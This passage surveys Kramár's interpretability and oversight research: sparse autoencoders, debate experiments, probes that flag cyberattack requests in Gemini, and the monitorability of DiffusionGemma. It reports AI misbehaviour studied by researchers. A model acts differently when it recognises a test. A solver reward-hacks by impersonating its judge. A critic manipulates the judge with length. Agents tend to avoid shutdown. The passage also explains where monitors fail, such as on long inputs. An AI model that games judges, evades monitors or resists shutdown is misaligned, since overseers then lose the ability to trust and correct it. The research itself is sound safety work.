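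Their direct comparison with AtP\* is less convincing. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, they reported an error of 4.4% for AtP, 2.9% for AtP\* and 1.0% for their correction. But they had rebuilt AtP\* from the paper, and their version of GradDrop suppresses gradients from components "whose activation region changes under perturbation", with no extra computation. The original GradDrop needs a separate backward pass for each layer. They also measured their large gains on neurons using values taken before the activation function. Kramár and colleagues used the values after it, where AtP's error was only about 4% and the correction reduced it by 7%.

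The remaining error matters less if the researcher verifies the results. In GPT-2, AtP ranked the 7th most important attention head 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. A researcher who checks the top 30 heads by actually patching them would find it with or without the correction, but one who takes the top ten from the list without checking would miss it even after the correction.

### Sparse autoencoders

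Even a perfect ranking of neurons may not explain much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units. They are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One SAE for GPT-2 expands 768 activations into 24,576 possible features, most of which are zero for any given token.

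In the standard version, an encoder turns the activation vector x into feature strengths f, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W₁ · x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂ · f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

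The penalty also makes the remaining features too weak. Suppose the best value for a feature is 1.0 and λ is 0.2. Training minimises (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 0.9, so the SAE underestimates the feature's strength.

Kramár co-authored two papers on this problem in 2024, both led by Senthooran Rajamanoharan. The Gated SAE, from April, separates deciding which features are active from estimating how strong they are, and applies the penalty only to the first step. The JumpReLU SAE, from July, gives each feature a learned threshold and sets values below it to zero while leaving those above it unchanged. The penalty is the number of active features, so shrinking an active feature from 1.0 to 0.9 doesn't reduce it. Since this count doesn't change smoothly as the weights change, training has to use an approximate gradient.

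In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to do more basic science on SAEs and to scale them to larger models. On 31 July it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, with Kramár again among the authors. The SAEs cover every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Outside researchers could now study these models without the expense of training SAEs themselves.

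### Negative results

An SAE can reconstruct activations well from few features and still not be useful. In March 2025, the team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. It compared them with linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. Kramár was fifth of the eight authors, and the post credits the probing experiments to Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and Arthur Conmy.

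They expected a linear probe to do well on prompts like those in its training data, but also to learn accidental patterns from that data. They thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should do better on unfamiliar prompts. To test this, they trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks (additions meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request). Some prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as synonyms for its key words.

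The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers with a single SAE feature did much worse, even on the training data. With somewhere between 5 and 20 features, they were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

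The SAEs did not capture some of the information. A linear probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions instead of the original activations lost 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The SAEs did help expose an accidental clue in the data. A feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental clues before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

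Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the right concepts or whether harmful intent is too vague to be built from a few of them. They would not have changed direction because of this result alone, but other groups had found similar problems when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer their behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which two members of the team co-wrote, found that simple baselines could match SAEs even at spotting accidental correlations and poor data. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they outperform other methods. It made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

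#### Objections

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that even a perfect SAE might do worse on such a test. In his view the result counted against interpretability in general, since a plain classifier had worked without anyone needing to understand the model. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the classifier may rely on.

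Nanda answered that the priorities changed because of several failed applications and known defects of SAEs, such as missing features. He also thought the size of the gap was informative, because an SAE that had found the right concepts should at least have come close. This seems to justify lower expectations of SAEs as practical classifiers, but it doesn't settle Marks's point, because nobody knows how well a perfect SAE would have done.

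Another commenter objected that the test began with a human definition of harm. The SAE might have found a slightly different concept that the model uses, which would match the labels less well but describe the model more accurately. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

### Pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025, the team extended this change to its research as a whole in two posts that Kramár co-signed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI (AI with general human-level abilities) and to measure progress on "proxy tasks". These are tasks with a clear result on today's models, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into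 a model.

The team gave its own SAE work as a cautionary example. For much of 2024 it had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a given number of features. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful, so better scores were little evidence of whether the approach was working. The team thought it had learned much more from practical tests, including the failed one. It also listed self-repair, the phenomenon behind the Hydra effect, as one obstacle to full reverse-engineering.

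Its main positive example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests, but it often recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find the vector, and SAEs did no better. The team concluded that researchers should try the simplest methods first.

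A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work this way. The post allows some curiosity-driven work, but recommends setting a time limit and then looking for a task that can confirm the result. The team's own target is two weeks. This approach suits work that builds on existing tools better than the kind of discovery the commenter meant. The team accepted that complete reverse-engineering might still succeed and described it as one bet among several.

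The companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, set out where Google DeepMind thought the field could contribute. One example was working out whether a model that inserts a security flaw into monitoring code was scheming or merely confused. The team considered interpretability good at finding unexpected clues in such cases but weak at giving complete or precise explanations, so the team did not expect to use it to prove that a model is safe. The post recommended probes that need little compute for monitoring, and listed SAEs among the ways to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour or search large collections of text for patterns.

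On 22 December 2025, the team announced Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for the newer Gemma 3 models. Kramár was again an author. The release fits the team's position in March. It had stopped treating better SAEs as its main research goal, but still thought SAEs useful enough to train a new set for other researchers.

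## Supervising language models: debate and activation probes

Kramár has also worked on how to supervise language models, both during training and in use. Training relies partly on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to give more of the kind they rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If they can't follow a long proof or program, they may reward work that only looks right, and the model then learns to produce more of it. Research on scalable oversight aims to help weaker supervisors, whether people or less capable models, judge the work of stronger AI systems.

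Even perfect ratings would not determine which goal a system ends up pursuing, because many goals can fit the same ratings. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, defined the set of goals consistent with an agent's training rewards and assumed that the agent learns one of them. With some further simplifications, they proved that an agent able to choose between shutting down and avoiding shutdown in a new situation is likely to avoid it, roughly because an agent that keeps running can reach most goals more easily. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists this among several "power-seeking theorems" and cautions that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to the general claim.

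### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may not need to find them alone. Like the sanctions in Kramár's Diplomacy research, debate relies on one agent's interests to penalize dishonesty by another.

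Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how well this works with current models. Kramár was the third of 11 authors. Every question had two possible answers, and the judge, also a language model, chose one of them under one of three procedures:

- **Direct answering.** The judge sees the question and both answers, and chooses without help.
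- **Consultancy.** A strong model argues for one answer, and the judge asks it questions. After three rounds the judge chooses. The researchers ran each question twice, so that the consultant argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.
- **Debate.** Two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers. In each of three rounds they write their arguments at the same time, after reading the earlier rounds. The judge reads the whole exchange and chooses.

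The study used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three reading tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. They could quote from it, and a program checked that the quotes were real. In five other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The ninth task used questions with images. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater or consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and, for comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. A judge could therefore be weaker than the debaters because it lacked the article, was a less capable model, or both.

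On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering without the article, except for Gemma 7B, which did no better with a debate than without the article. But all four judges did best when they could read the article, so the debates conveyed only part of what it contained.

Where the judge had the same information, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over direct answering. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if debate had no effect), but one such result among so many comparisons is weak evidence. The difference was not significant for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and the weakest and strongest judges did worse with debate. On the image task, where Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly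 (p = 0.11).

Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less impressive than it seems. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always accepted the consultant's answer would have been right only 50% of the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that this made consultancy easy to beat, and looked at a more realistic version in which the strong model argued for the answer it chose. The model chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions without an article and 71% of those with images.

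In this version, consultants convinced the judge about equally often whether they were right or wrong. When an opponent challenged the strong model, the judge rejected far more of its wrong answers, but also some more of its right ones. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose the strong model is right 84% of the time. A judge that always agrees with it is 84% accurate but catches no errors. A judge that accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones is also about 84% accurate (0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.50), but it provides feedback that could correct the model.

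Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, although the chance to answer an opponent is supposed to be one of debate's main strengths. The researchers read the transcripts of 12 logic questions that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge itself had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Stronger debaters did lead to somewhat more accurate judgments, mainly on the reading tasks.

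The researchers got these results from models they had only instructed to debate. The theoretical case for debate concerns models trained to win debates, so the study could not test it.

### Training with debate

In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team that did not include Kramár published the most relevant test so far, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions and did not change during training. In the debate version, the same model learned to act as both solver and critic. The critic attacked each solution before the judge voted on it eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

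Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, which was also slightly higher than without one (74.7% compared with 72.6%). Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because on tasks without known answers, people can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

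The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues restricted it to 50 to 150 words. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argued that a dishonest critic is acceptable in principle because developers would keep only the solver's first answer in deployment. But they admitted that the word limit might also exclude substantive objections. Debate also requires both sides to try to win, but two already misaligned models could collude instead.

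Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, on code and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. As in the 2024 study, further rounds had no measurable benefit.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. The starting figure was low because the researchers had about half of the participants begin with a false belief, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. AI judges showed no consistent gain. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from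 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Debate can therefore make training with an AI judge more robust, at least on mathematics. Nobody has yet shown this for tasks where the right answer is a matter of judgment, which need it most.

### Probes for Gemini

Supervision continues after training because some users ask deployed models for help with harmful projects. Kramár and Arthur Conmy contributed equally as lead authors to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to recognise because they resemble questions from people who defend computer systems. A second language model could check every request, but if it were as capable as the first, this could double the cost. A probe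 costs far less because it uses activations that the monitored model already computes.

The simplest kind takes the activation vector x from a middle layer for each of the n tokens in a prompt. It multiplies each vector by learned weights w and averages the results:

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the request as harmful. The researchers chose the threshold on separate data. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since nearly all users are harmless.

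Averaging fails on long inputs. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. In a 40-token prompt, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags it. If the same request is part of 100,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is about −1 and the probe misses it. This is a practical problem because Gemini accepts inputs of around a million tokens.

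The MultiMax score replaces the average with a maximum. A small network first turns each activation x into a new vector y. The probe has several heads, each with its own weights v, and each head keeps only its highest score for any token:

score = max(v₁ · y) + max(v₂ · y) + …

In the example, the highest token score stays at 4 no matter how much harmless text surrounds the request. But every extra token is another chance for a misleadingly high score. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a compromise for their further tests, which computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages.

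| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The attention probe, an earlier design, learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it could still miss a short request in a long input. Training it on long inputs reduced its weighted error to 2.38%, at 22 times the training cost. The selected probe came close to that error rate after training only on short inputs. A plain linear probe had outperformed SAEs on harmful requests in the team's 2025 tests, but here it missed almost every long attack. Even with a pragmatic preference for simple methods, researchers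 still need to test them under the conditions in which people will use them.

The weighted error is low largely because it gives heavy weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, which are rare. The selected probe still missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26% of those that developed over several turns of conversation.

To improve on this, the researchers combined the probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as harmful, and sends the uncertain cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe alone costs over 10,000 times less than a language-model classifier. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error than either classifier alone. The error bars were wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the cascade clearly costs less than using the language model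 for every request.

The methods did little to reduce the success of attacks adapted to them, but the findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini.

### The transparency of DiffusionGemma

Another way to supervise a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Most language models write one token at a time, so a long calculation has to pass through text that a monitor can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026) examines a Google DeepMind model for which this is less clear. Kramár wrote the original infrastructure for interpretability work on the model.

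DiffusionGemma begins with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together, usually in 12 to 16 steps. Each step passes the current tokens to the next, along with a vector for each position that people can't read directly. The researchers distinguished *variable transparency*, which means that people can understand the model's intermediate states, from *algorithmic transparency*, which means that they can use these states to reconstruct how the model reached its answer.

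For the first kind they used opaque serial depth, a measure from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah's *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). It is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a readable state. DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model, if the vectors between steps count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable.

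There was reason to hope these vectors were readable. Each one is an average of the model's representations of possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the one for "cat" plus 0.4 times the one for "dog". When the researchers removed the information about all tokens with a probability below 3%, the model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining tokens were the same as, or similar to, the final token at that position or a nearby one.

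They also tested monitorability, or how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what it writes. In one type of test, they changed the prompt in a way that affected the model's behaviour, and the monitor had to detect the effect on the model's reasoning. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally monitorable. But DiffusionGemma's responses usually filled many canvases, which it writes one after another like an ordinary language model, so reasoning within a single canvas could be harder to monitor.

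Algorithmic transparency was lower. When the researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to give the answer before its working, it wrote 9, worked through the squares later in the text, and then changed the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of certain 3s. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it. A monitor given only the finished text would miss a step the answer depended on.

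According to *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, the post accompanying the paper, many arguments that a model is safe to deploy now depend on monitoring its chain of thought. The team wanted developers to run similar audits whenever a new design moves more of the reasoning out of readable text. The team did not consider DiffusionGemma a concern, but warned that a different design or heavier training could make such models harder to read.

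*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (November 2026) is more pessimistic. It predicts that text diffusion models will reason much less legibly than ordinary ones, especially after large amounts of reinforcement learning. This is a suspicion rather than an experimental result, but it points to a gap in such audits. The paper's version of serial depth counts the tokens between steps as readable even if nobody can follow the reasoning in them, so a low score could not rule out illegible reasoning.
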